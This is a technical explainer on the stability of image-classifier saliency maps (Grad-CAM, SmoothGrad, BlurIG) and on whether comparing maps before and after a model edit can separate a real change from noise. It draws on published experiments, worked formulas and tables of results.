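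Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, modified VGG-16 so that its output layers ignored the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last grid. Nothing in the bottom 54 pixels of an image could then affect the prediction. After training, the network still reached 87.0% top-five accuracy on ImageNet. The researchers gave it images with one object in the usable upper part and another of the same class in the unusable lower part. Grad-CAM and several related methods highlighted much of the lower part anyway. Grad-CAM could therefore still highlight a watermark at the bottom of a photograph after an edit had stopped the network from using it.

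They also proved that in a small network with random weights and more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image is not blank, even at disconnected positions. The proof doesn't cover trained networks, so the VGG-16 experiment is the more relevant evidence.

Averaging the gradients loses nothing at the last layer of ResNet-50, where the gradient is the same at every position. Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM and their variant give identical maps for such networks. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) reports ImageNet results that fit this proof, with both methods overlapping the object boxes equally at all three thresholds. If Daroya and colleagues computed their maps at the last layer of ResNet-50, gradient averaging cannot explain Grad-CAM's low score on their bird images.

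### Evidence from outside the cell

Grad-CAM starts from the finished feature maps. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that it therefore explains only the last part of a network, which is easier than explaining all of it. Grad-CAM doesn't show which pixels the earlier layers used to produce a cell's value, or how they used them.

The area of the image that can influence a cell, called its receptive field, can extend far outside the cell. In the masked VGG-16, the output layers used only the top five rows of cells, which lie over the top 80 pixels of the image. The network could still use anything in the top 170 pixels, because a cell's receptive field extended 90 pixels below its lower edge. In ResNet-50, tracing the filters back from the last layer gives a receptive field more than 400 pixels wide, so almost any pixel of a 224-pixel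 image can influence almost any cell.

Mucsányi and colleagues note that, in the worst case, a map may not mark the pixel responsible for the prediction. In the earlier example, the planted sticker might be in a corner of the image while the network's layers pass the evidence to cells near the centre. The edit would then brighten the centre of the map instead of the corner with the sticker.

It is less clear how often this happens. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) builds on an earlier finding that pixels' influence within a receptive field is roughly bell-shaped, so those near the middle matter most. Draelos and Carin consider it acceptable to enlarge the map because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships.

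Zhang and Günther disagree, based on a test of individual cells. They altered an image in 500 small steps to push all the feature values in one cell towards zero, then recorded which pixels had changed. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of a ResNet101 depended on a small part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. They also tested face-recognition networks on a face in profile. Each cell in the shallowest network depended mainly on a fixed local area, but in the deeper networks, cells at the top of the grid depended on the centre of the face.

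They conclude that simply enlarging such maps is unreliable. Their examples show that an enlarged map can mark the wrong place, but one bear and one face are not enough to tell how common this is. The test also finds the pixels that most easily suppress a cell's value, which may not be the pixels that produced it.

### Errors from enlarging the map

Even if every cell drew only on the pixels beneath it, enlarging the map could still mislead. In *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness*, Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2025) describe how enlargement can hide areas that mattered and highlight areas that did not. They tested images of a square, a triangle and a circle, each with a different correct map. After enlargement from 7 by 7 cells to 224 by 224 pixels, the three maps looked practically the same, even with a smoother interpolation formula. Interpolation cannot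 recover the outline of a small shape because the original 49 values are too few to record it. The examples were selected as illustrations, and the short workshop paper doesn't report how often such errors occur. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) also warns that enlargement introduces artefacts and obscures fine detail.

Zhang and Günther removed the pixels that each map ranked highest and measured how quickly the network's performance declined, with higher scores for a faster decline. With 10% of the pixels removed, Grad-CAM scored 0.27 and their own pixel-level method scored 0.43. With 50% removed, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, at 2.26 to 2.17. Grad-CAM thus seems to find the right general area but rank the pixels within it poorly, as one would expect from a coarse map with so few values. However, the test may favour their method, which builds its maps by changing the pixels that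 most affect the class score.

### Why the same steps make the map stable

If each cell averaged its 1,024 pixels, independent noise would shrink by a factor of 32, the square root of 1,024. A change confined to the beak's 144 pixels would shrink only by a factor of about 7, so it would stand out from the noise about 4.5 times more clearly in the cell than in a single pixel, although its exact position would be lost. Real cells are not plain averages, but the example shows that a coarse map can detect a change well while locating it poorly.

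The Grad-CAM weights also make the maps more stable. In the last layer of ResNet-50, they equal $w_k^c/Z$, so they depend on the trained network and the class but not on the image. Brightening or blurring a photograph can therefore change only the feature maps. Training on flipped and brightened images helps to stabilise these too, because the network has to learn features that respond to an object despite such changes.

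The later steps hide much of the variation that remains. Changes in cells that stay below zero disappear because those cells are all set to zero, and a patch that is blank in both maps has an SSIM of 1. Interpolation turns the other cells into broad, gentle slopes. If a highlight 64 pixels wide shifts by 8 pixels, most of it still overlaps its old position, whereas a highlight 5 pixels wide would not overlap at all.

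### What Grad-CAM can still show

Grad-CAM can reveal an edit that moves the evidence from one object to another, or between large parts of the same object. Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 search-engine images of each. In those images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network reached only 82% accuracy in testing, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles.

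The researchers then added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. It reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set. In the example images, the maps now highlighted a white coat and stethoscope for a doctor and short sleeves for a nurse. Selvaraju and colleagues show only a few images and don't report how often the highlight moved. Still, someone checking an edit would hope to see this kind of change, and Grad-CAM also passes the weight-randomisation tests mentioned earlier.

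The size of the parts in the image determines whether such a shift is visible. If one person fills the frame, the face and the coat are several cells apart. In a group photograph where each person is 40 pixels tall, a person's face and coat would fall in the same ResNet-50 cell or in neighbouring ones, and the map might hardly change.

For networks like ResNet-50, you can recover some of the lost information by comparing the 49 values before software removes the negative ones and rescales the rest. The differences in these values between the two versions of the network add up to the change in the class score, apart from any change in the constant $b_c$. In the grass example, this comparison would show increases of 0.8 and 2.4 in two cells where the finished map shows nothing. It would not reveal a switch from beak to eye within one cell, or which pixels a cell's value came from.

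## Why do SmoothGrad and BlurIG maps change when the image barely does?

Grad-CAM works with a coarse grid of cells near the end of the network, whereas SmoothGrad and BlurIG build their maps from the gradient of the class score at each pixel. This gradient can differ sharply between two images that look the same. BlurIG also multiplies the gradient by a term that depends on the image's contrast.

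### Gradients that jump between similar images

Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 and VGG-16, pass their intermediate values through ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as every unit stays on the same side of zero, the network is exactly linear and its gradient is constant. When a small change to the image pushes one unit across zero, the network switches to a different linear function and the gradient jumps. The class score doesn't jump, because the two functions are equal at the crossing point.

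A function of two pixels is enough to show this:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$$

A function that returns the larger of two pixel values can have very different gradients for nearly identical images. At (0.51, 0.50) the output is 0.51 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.50, 0.51) the output is the same, but the gradient is (0, 1). Each pixel has changed by only 0.01, but the highlight has moved from one pixel to the other. Both gradient maps are correct because the function depends on whichever pixel is larger, so an unstable map can accurately describe a model whose gradient changes abruptly.

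Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) exploited this irregularity in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They searched for tiny changes to a photograph that would alter its saliency map as much as possible without altering the predicted class. In their examples, the altered photographs looked the same as the originals, but the maps moved to parts of the picture that no person would consider relevant. The attack worked on input gradients, on Integrated Gradients and on DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image.

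Ghorbani and colleagues searched for small image changes that would alter a saliency map, which required the derivative of the map with respect to each pixel. In a ReLU network this derivative is zero almost everywhere, because the gradient changes only in jumps. They therefore designed their attacks on a version of the network with a smooth substitute for ReLU, and the altered images also changed the original network's maps.

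Deliberate attacks show the worst case, but *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports that random noise on handwritten digits also changed the maps considerably while the predicted probability barely moved. Every method compared was affected. LIME was affected most even though it scores patches of neighbouring pixels, so scoring patches rather than single pixels does not by itself make a map stable.

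### SmoothGrad is the gradient of a blurred model

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, blamed the speckle in gradient maps on these rapid fluctuations. Their remedy is to make $n$ copies of the image, add fresh Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ to every pixel value, compute the gradient for each copy and average the results:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

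"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. Using more than 50 noisy copies of the image changed the maps little, as judged by eye.

With an unlimited number of copies, the average becomes an expected value, and the order of averaging and differentiating no longer matters:

$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla S_c(x+\epsilon)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb E\big[S_c(x+\epsilon)\big] = \nabla \tilde S_c(x)$$

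Here $\tilde S_c(x)$ is the average score that the network gives to noisy versions of $x$. SmoothGrad therefore approximates the gradient of a different model, whose score surface is a blurred copy of the original's. (The equation holds for gradients with their plus and minus signs. A program that takes absolute values before averaging computes something else.)

The blurred model has no jumps. In the two-pixel example with a noise width of 0.15, the smoothed gradient at (0.51, 0.50) is about (0.52, 0.48), and after the swap it is (0.48, 0.52). The two maps are now nearly the same, but neither shows that the original function depends on only one pixel at a time.

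### How much noise is enough

The right amount of noise depends on how finely the model's gradient fluctuates. Take a one-pixel model that is almost a straight line:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(200x)$$

Its output never strays more than 0.01 from $x$, but its gradient is $1 + 2\cos(200x)$, which swings between −1 and 3. A step of 0.016 is enough to go from one extreme to the other. Gaussian noise leaves the average slope of 1 alone and shrinks the ripple around it:

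$$\tilde f'(x) = 1 + 2e^{-(200\sigma)^2/2}\cos(200x)$$

| Noise width | Size of ripple | Range of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 to 3 |
| 0.005 | 1.2 | −0.2 to 2.2 |
| 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.98 to 1.02 |

Noise that is narrow compared with the gradient's fluctuations leaves most of the instability in place. With a noise width of 0.005, the sign of the gradient still depends on tiny changes in $x$. Tripling the width makes the ripple more than fifty times smaller.

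There is also a general limit on how quickly a smoothed gradient can change. Let $K$ be the greatest steepness of the class score, so that the scores of two images $x$ and $y$ never differ by more than $K\lVert x-y\rVert$. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, give a short proof. It starts from a standard identity, Stein's lemma, which expresses the smoothed gradient without any derivative:

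$$\nabla \tilde S_c(x) = \mathbb E\Big[\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma^2}\, S_c(x+\epsilon)\Big]$$

Now subtract the same expression for $y$ and look along any direction $u$ of length 1:

$$u^\top\big(\nabla \tilde S_c(x) - \nabla \tilde S_c(y)\big) = \mathbb E\Big[\frac{u^\top\epsilon}{\sigma^2}\big(S_c(x+\epsilon) - S_c(y+\epsilon)\big)\Big] \le \frac{K}{\sigma}\lVert x-y\rVert$$

The last step holds because $u^\top\epsilon$ is typically of size $\sigma$, and the scores differ by at most $K\lVert x-y\rVert$. The smoothed gradient therefore changes at a rate of at most $K/\sigma$, so doubling the noise width halves the limit. The unsmoothed gradient of a ReLU network has no such limit because it can jump.

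SmoothGrad averages gradients over a finite number of noisy copies of the image, so its map also contains sampling error. If the gradients at one pixel vary with a standard deviation of $s$ from copy to copy, the average of $n$ copies has an error of about $s/\sqrt n$. Halving the error takes four times as many copies. Suppose the true average at a pixel is 0.1 and $s$ is 1. With 50 copies the error is 0.14, which is larger than the true average, and with 800 copies it is still 0.035. Running SmoothGrad twice on the same photograph with different random noise would give visibly different values at such a pixel.

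In *SAM*, a study of how saliency methods depend on their settings, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared SmoothGrad maps averaged over 50 to 800 noisy copies of an image. The maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 looked stable, but the values of individual pixels still varied. The difference between its 50-copy and 800-copy maps was over five times larger than for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes. The maps also depended strongly on the noise width. Fifty copies may therefore look like enough by eye but leave differences that matter when two maps are compared numerically.

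### Why it remains less stable than Grad-CAM

SmoothGrad is steadier than the raw gradient, but the limit of $K/\sigma$ is of little use for the alterations that Daroya and colleagues tested. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Raising each by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 brightens the photograph slightly, but moves it a distance of $0.05 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 19.4$. With a noise width of 0.15, the limit allows the smoothed gradient to change by up to $129K$. Since a gradient is never longer than $K$, two gradients can't differ by more than $2K$, so the limit adds no constraint. It falls below $2K$ only when the two images are less than 0.3 apart, which, spread evenly over the whole picture, is about a fifth of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

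SmoothGrad's 15% noise is independent at every pixel, so the increases and decreases mostly cancel, and the average brightness of a noisy copy typically changes by only 0.0004. Hardly any noisy copies of the original photograph are therefore 0.05 brighter overall, so SmoothGrad averages over separate sets of images before and after a 5% brightness shift. The two averages may still be similar, but the smoothing doesn't guarantee it.

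Training on brightened images doesn't guarantee a stable map, because it rewards the network for predicting the same class and doesn't directly constrain the gradient. Grad-CAM benefits more from this training because it adds up features that the network has learned to keep steady. It also uses no random noise. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the image but not over neighbouring pixels, so each pixel keeps its own error.

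SmoothGrad averages maps over noisy copies of an image, which cannot remove an error that all the copies share. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) showed this with two networks for handwritten digits, the second of which receives the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel value. The constants in the second network's first layer were adjusted to cancel the subtraction, so both networks give identical outputs and gradients. SmoothGrad maps of the plain gradient were the same for both networks. Maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel values differed because the pixel values had changed, and averaging these maps over noisy copies did not help. Kindermans and colleagues concluded that SmoothGrad inherits the sensitivity of the method it averages. This is right for systematic errors like this one, but averaging does reduce fluctuations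 that vary from copy to copy.

SmoothGrad's noise can introduce error by pushing pixel values outside the valid range. A white pixel already has the highest valid value, so it goes out of range in about half of the noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle in SmoothGrad maps to these values and puts their share at up to 12.62%. Mucsányi and colleagues describe keeping every copy inside the valid range. If a program does this by clipping the values, however, the copies no longer average to the original image. At a noise width of 0.15, white pixels become 0.06 darker on average and black pixels 0.06 brighter.

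### More smoothing makes the map less specific to the model

If noise steadies the map, a user could add more. Ye and Farnia studied the drawbacks of doing so, but they looked at how much a map changes when someone retrains the network on different examples from the same source, not when the image changes. Such a change is irrelevant to a scientist who uses the map to learn about the data, but they accept that sensitivity to it is valuable to an engineer looking for the cause of a mistake.

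They first proved an upper limit on how far the maps can differ when one of $N$ training examples changes. The limit for the raw gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$. For SmoothGrad, they multiply it by a factor that falls as the noise grows:

$$\text{factor} \propto \sigma^{-1/(\beta c + 1)}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how quickly the slope of the training loss can change, and $c$ sets the size of the training steps. The paper's introduction describes the improvement as a factor of $1/\sigma$, but the theorem gives that factor only when $\beta c$ is close to zero. Doubling the noise lowers the limit by about 50% in that case, by 29% when $\beta c$ is 1, and by 7% when it is 9.

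A second result limits the fidelity error, the distance between the smoothed map and the raw gradient. For an image with $m$ pixel values, it is at most

$$\Lambda\, \sigma\sqrt m$$

where $\Lambda$ depends on the sizes of the network's weights. The limit grows in proportion to the noise width, because the noisy copies lie further from the original image. It cannot hold for networks with jumps in their gradient. Just above zero, for instance, the function $\max(0, x)$ has a gradient of 1, while its smoothed gradient is close to 0.5 however narrow the noise is. Both results are also only ceilings, and an error can stay the same while its ceiling moves.

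Experiments therefore had to test whether the errors themselves behave this way. Ye and Farnia split ImageNet and CIFAR-10 each into two disjoint halves, trained one network on each half, and compared the two networks' maps for the same test images. As the noise increased, the distance between the maps fell consistently, and their distance from the raw gradient rose. The maps may have become closer partly because they faded. Averaging gradients that point in different directions makes a map fainter, and two faint maps are closer together even if their patterns are no more alike.

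SSIM and the overlap of the 500 highest-scoring pixels are less vulnerable to this problem. The researchers calculated both for 512 ImageNet photographs, with noise of 15% and 100 copies. These are some of the results:

| Difference between the two networks | Method | SSIM, unsmoothed | SSIM, smoothed | Overlap, unsmoothed | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Input gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
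| Training images | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Training images | Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| Training procedure | Input gradient | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| Training procedure | Grad-CAM | 0.729 | 0.754 | 0.070 | 0.165 |
| Design (Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T) | Input gradient | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |
| Design (Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T) | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.053 | 0.121 |

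Smoothing doubled the overlap for the input gradient when only the training images differed, but the maps still differed considerably. An overlap of 0.122 means that the two maps share about 109 of their top 500 pixels. SSIM improved less, and for the pair of Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T it stayed the same or fell. SSIM and overlap both benefited most from an intermediate noise width, so adding more noise does not always make the maps more alike.

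Grad-CAM has a much higher SSIM than SmoothGrad (0.872 versus 0.227) but a slightly lower overlap (0.110 versus 0.122). Ye and Farnia attribute the high SSIM to Grad-CAM's concentrated, block-like patterns. In their appendix, they describe rendering Grad-CAM maps as colours laid over the photograph. If they calculated SSIM on those pictures, the shared photograph would have raised the score. Grad-CAM's overlap can still be low because the 500 pixels compared cover only about half of one Grad-CAM cell, so a small shift in the peak can replace most of them.

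A map that changes less after retraining may also change less after a model edit that someone wants to check. Suppose an edit turns the one-pixel model $f(x) = x$ into $x + 0.01\sin(200x)$. The raw gradient changes by up to 2, but SmoothGrad with a noise width of 0.015 changes by at most about 0.02. Missing this edit may not matter, since it hardly affects the output. It would matter more if an edit made the network respond to a faint watermark, and SmoothGrad's added noise masked that watermark. SmoothGrad might then show no trace of the edit, even though the network responds to the watermark in every image without the added noise.

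Losing fidelity to the raw gradient doesn't always make a map less faithful, though. The one-input network from the first section, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, has a gradient of zero at $x = 2$, although the input is responsible for the whole output. SmoothGrad with a noise width of 1 gives the input a score of 0.16. This counts as a fidelity error, but the smoothed map is arguably better because it gives the input some credit.

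### When one network's map starts to look like another's

Bansal and colleagues found a related effect by changing the number of copies instead of the noise width. They compared SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary ResNet-50 with raw gradient maps from a second ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial noise. The second network is a substantially different classifier, with 56% accuracy on ImageNet compared with 76% for the first. The test used 1,735 photographs that both networks classify correctly.

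As the number of copies rose from 0 to 800, the first network's maps became steadily more similar to the second's. Average SSIM rose to as much as 1.4 times its original value. The same trend appeared with two other similarity measures and with a second pair of networks. Bansal and colleagues warn that smoothing may mislead users by making the explanations of different classifiers look alike.

The warning is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show that SmoothGrad creates a false similarity. With a fixed noise width, extra copies only remove sampling error, and random speckle lowers the SSIM between any two maps. Two networks that both recognise a goblet may rely on the same outline, which becomes visible once the speckle is gone. The average SSIM was also only 0.239 before smoothing, so a 1.4-fold increase brings it to about 0.33, and the maps are still far from identical. The practical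 danger is comparing maps made with different numbers of copies. If an engineer uses 50 copies before a model edit and 800 after it, some of the difference between the maps comes from the settings.

### BlurIG's path from a blurred picture to a sharp one

BlurIG, which uses no random noise, starts from a copy of the photograph so blurred that it holds no recognisable detail, then sharpens it step by step (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020, *Attribution in Scale and Space*). At every step it computes the gradient for each pixel and multiplies it by how much that pixel changes as the picture sharpens. The map shows the sum of these products for each pixel.

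Let $B_\alpha$ be the image after Gaussian blurring by an amount $\alpha$, with $B_0$ the original. The score of pixel $p$ is

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_p = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial F(B_\alpha)}{\partial B_{\alpha,p}}\ \frac{\partial B_{\alpha,p}}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

BlurIG is Integrated Gradients with a different path, so its scores still add up to the difference in output between the sharp image and the fully blurred one.

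BlurIG's main advantage is that users don't have to choose a baseline image. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives no credit to black pixels. A random-noise baseline avoids this, but it can add shapes to the intermediate images that are not in the photograph, and the map may then highlight them. In one example, Integrated Gradients with such a baseline highlighted spots well away from a starfish. Gaussian blurring never creates a new bright or dark spot or strengthens an existing one. Xu and colleagues cite a theorem that, among filters of its kind, only Gaussian blurring has this property and also treats all directions and scales alike. Users still have to choose the maximum blur and the number of steps.

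"Attribution in Scale and Space", which introduced BlurIG, tests whether the path passes through plausible images by recording the last class the network predicted before it switched to the right one. For a lemon, that class was most often "ping-pong ball" on BlurIG's path. Across 5,000 photographs, it was slightly closer to the right class in a dictionary-based tree of categories with BlurIG (an average distance of 8.59) than with a noise baseline (9.17).

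BlurIG can also find small pieces of evidence. For a container that the network classified as eggnog, BlurIG marked the printed label, while Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients marked the top of the container. The network classified similar containers without a label as "water jug", which suggests that BlurIG was right to mark the label. But over 9,684 ImageNet photographs, BlurIG was no better than Grad-CAM at ranking pixels inside the object's box above those outside it (0.738 compared with 0.742, where 0.5 is chance). On 141 retinal images with much smaller targets, BlurIG scored higher than Grad-CAM (0.831 compared with 0.817).

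### Why contrast changes a BlurIG map

BlurIG averages gradients along its path, which smooths out some of their jumps. But it follows only one line of images, and a slightly altered photograph has a slightly different line that can cross the jumps at other places. The second factor in the integral adds another source of change. Xu and colleagues show that it equals

$$\frac{\partial B_\alpha}{\partial \alpha} = \frac14\nabla^2 B_\alpha$$

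$\nabla^2$ is the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. It is zero in flat parts of the picture and large on either side of an edge, and engineers have long used it to detect edges. At each step, a pixel in a flat area therefore scores close to zero even if its gradient is large. Xu and colleagues observed this in a photograph of a baboon, where Integrated Gradients marked the pink face or the light areas, depending on the baseline, while BlurIG traced the shape of the head and limbs.

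They did not measure how their maps respond to altered photographs, but the formula allows some predictions. Consider a row of six pixels that rises in two steps, and a copy after equalisation, which spreads the brightness values evenly:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Laplacian | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
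| Equalised brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Laplacian | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

If the network's gradient is the same at every pixel, the left edge has a quarter of the right edge's weight in the original row, but the two edges have equal weight after equalisation. This part of the map therefore changes even though the gradient is the same for both rows.

Other alterations should do less harm. Adding the same amount to every pixel does not change the Laplacian, provided no values are clipped. Multiplying all values by the same number multiplies every weight by that number, which makes no difference once software rescales the map. Flipping the image flips the weights with it. The gradients may still change in all these cases, but the weights do not add to the problem. This could explain why BlurIG coped with a flip but not with equalisation in the examples of Daroya and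 colleagues, though two photographs are weak evidence.

Slight blurring is a special case because its effect on a BlurIG map can be worked out exactly. Blurring a picture twice is the same as blurring it once by the combined amount. BlurIG therefore uses the same series of images for a photograph already blurred by an amount $s$ as for the original, except that the series stops at $s$. The two maps differ by exactly the contribution of the missing steps.

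How much those steps contribute depends on which features the network uses. Xu and colleagues found that a network recognised a steel arch bridge mostly while the width of the blur fell from 6 to 3, and a Maltese dog mostly while it fell from 3 to 0, so light blurring should change the dog's map more than the bridge's. If the output stays the same, the missing scores add up to zero, but individual pixels can still have large positive or negative scores.

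The preference for edges weakens over the path as a whole. Heavy blurring spreads the influence of an edge into the flat areas around it, and the weights of a pixel over all steps add up to the difference between its value and the average of the image. For a linear model with a weight $w_p$ for each pixel, BlurIG therefore reduces to

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_p = w_p\,(x_p - \bar x)$$

where $\bar x$ is the average value in that colour channel. The picture shows through in the map, as it does with Integrated Gradients, and a pixel of exactly average colour always scores zero.

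BlurIG's weights depend only on the photograph, so they are the same for two versions of a network given the same image. Any difference between the two BlurIG maps comes from the gradients, but the weights affect how visible it is. If an edit makes a linear model rely on a patch of average grey, the BlurIG map stays blank there before and after the edit, while a plain gradient map would show the change.

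## How can a change caused by a model edit be told apart from noise in the maps?

People compare saliency maps from before and after an edit to detect whether it changed what the network relies on in an image, and to locate the change. A method can do well at one task and badly at the other. The Grad-CAM cell that dropped from 10 to 9 when an edit weakened the network's response to a bird's beak would be a reliable sign of the edit if nothing else changed its value, but it couldn't show where in the cell the edit took effect. A pixel-level map might dim exactly at the beak but also change at hundreds of other pixels, and then nobody could pick out the change that matters.

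### Why an unstable method seems to respond to everything

The noise floor is how much two maps differ when the model has not changed in any relevant way. This difference can come from slight variations between photographs, the random samples in SmoothGrad, or randomness in training. A difference between the maps from two versions of a network is evidence of an edit only if it exceeds the noise floor.

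A simplified calculation shows how the floor can mislead. Suppose each map consists of a pattern that reflects the network, plus noise that is independent from map to map. Let $r$ be the pattern's share of the map's variance, and $q$ the correlation between the patterns of the two versions. If both maps have the same mean and variance, and the constants in SSIM are negligible, then

$$1 - \mathrm{SSIM} = 1 - rq$$

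Without an edit, $q$ is 1 and the difference is $1-r$, which is the noise floor. If an edit lowers $q$ to 0.8, the difference rises from 0.10 to 0.28 for a steady method with $r = 0.9$, and from 0.50 to 0.60 for a noisy one with $r = 0.5$. The edit adds 0.18 to the steady method's difference and 0.10 to the noisy one's, but comparing only the final differences would make the noisy method seem about twice as sensitive.

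The variation in the noise floor matters as well as its level. If the noisy method's maps always differed by exactly 0.50 without an edit, a difference of 0.60 after an edit would clearly be due to the edit. But if the differences without an edit ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, a value of 0.60 could be noise alone.

### A rough calculation from the COSE supplement

The supplement by Daroya and colleagues gives enough data for a first estimate. One figure compares a fully trained network's map of a single image with maps from earlier checkpoints. Another gives the SSIM values for the five example pairs mentioned earlier, in which the prediction stays correct after a rotation, a colour change, a vertical shift, a change in brightness or an upside-down flip. One minus the average of those five values gives a rough noise floor.

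| Method | Change, 0% trained to fully trained | Change, 30% trained to fully trained | Noise floor | Ratio of 30% change to floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 1.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| BlurIG | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

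Between the 30% checkpoint and the finished network, BlurIG's map changes more than twice as much as Grad-CAM's. But harmless alterations change BlurIG's maps by about as much as that, while Grad-CAM's map changes nearly twice as much between the two networks as it does under harmless alterations. Of the three main methods, Grad-CAM's map changes least between the networks but best distinguishes a real model change from noise.

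The intermediate checkpoints support the same conclusion. As training progresses from 0% to 30%, Grad-CAM's distance from its final map falls steadily, from 0.69 to 0.45, 0.37 and 0.26. SmoothGrad's distance falls from 0.85 to 0.41 and then stays there, as it would if most of the remaining difference were noise.

These ratios come from single illustrations of different images, so they are very uncertain. Grad-CAM's ratio ranges from 0.9 to 8.7 depending on which of the five values behind its floor is used in place of their average. The other coarse methods also do worse than Grad-CAM here. Grad-CAM++ barely exceeds its floor and LIME falls well below its own, so marking broad regions isn't enough for a method to detect edits well.

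Another problem with using altered images as the noise floor is that an engineer comparing two versions of a network gives both the same photograph. Grad-CAM and BlurIG use no random samples, so if the network hadn't changed, the two maps would be identical. The altered copies instead show whether a finding from one photograph would also hold for a nearly identical one.

The effect of an edit can be told apart from noise only if the difference between the two versions' maps is stable, which is possible even if each map is not. Suppose a pixel scores 0.2 before an edit and 0.7 after it, and in a slightly brighter copy of the photograph it scores 0.6 and 1.1. The brightness change raises both scores by 0.4, but the edit adds 0.5 in both photographs. After a small edit, most jumps in the network's gradient may stay at roughly the same places, so much of the instability could cancel when one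 map is subtracted from the other, though it probably wouldn't after long retraining. SmoothGrad and BlurIG may therefore show small edits better than their instability suggests, but this can't be determined from the COSE figures, which don't compare the same altered images under two versions of a network.

### How far chance in training moves a map

Training a network twice gives two different sets of maps, because the starting weights and the order of the training images are random. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured this effect with 30 copies of each network. For every image they computed the average map $\mu$ over the copies and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, and divided the overall size of one by that of the other:

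$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the part of the map that all copies share is as large as the part that varies by chance. These are the averages on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
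| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

The distance between the maps of two separately trained copies is typically $\sqrt2\,\lVert\sigma\rVert$. With ResNet18, this distance is 2.4 times the size of the shared map for the input gradient, 2.1 times for SmoothGrad and 0.6 times for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad here averages Integrated Gradients maps instead of plain gradients, and the averaging did not raise the signal-to-noise ratio. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM again had the highest ratio with all three networks, but its ratio for VGG19 was only 0.82.

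Part of Grad-CAM's lead may come from the measure. Grad-CAM maps normally contain no negative values, so chance variation can't cancel out when the maps are averaged. If every pixel took an independent random value between 0 and 1 in each copy, the maps would hold no information but would still have a ratio of 1.73, compared with a ratio near 0 for random values between −1 and 1. Woerl and colleagues also compared the methods with a structural similarity measure, but only on four images. The ranking was similar, except that LIME placed lower.

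Whether this variation counts as noise depends on what the maps are used for. Woerl and colleagues want to learn about the data, so they treat every difference between copies as unwanted. They also think that some of the variation arises because the copies rely on different features of the same class, in which case the maps correctly show a difference between the networks. For an engineer, such a difference is real but may be unrelated to the purpose of the edit. For example, fine-tuning a network to ignore a watermark could, by chance, also make it rely on a dog's muzzle instead of its ears.

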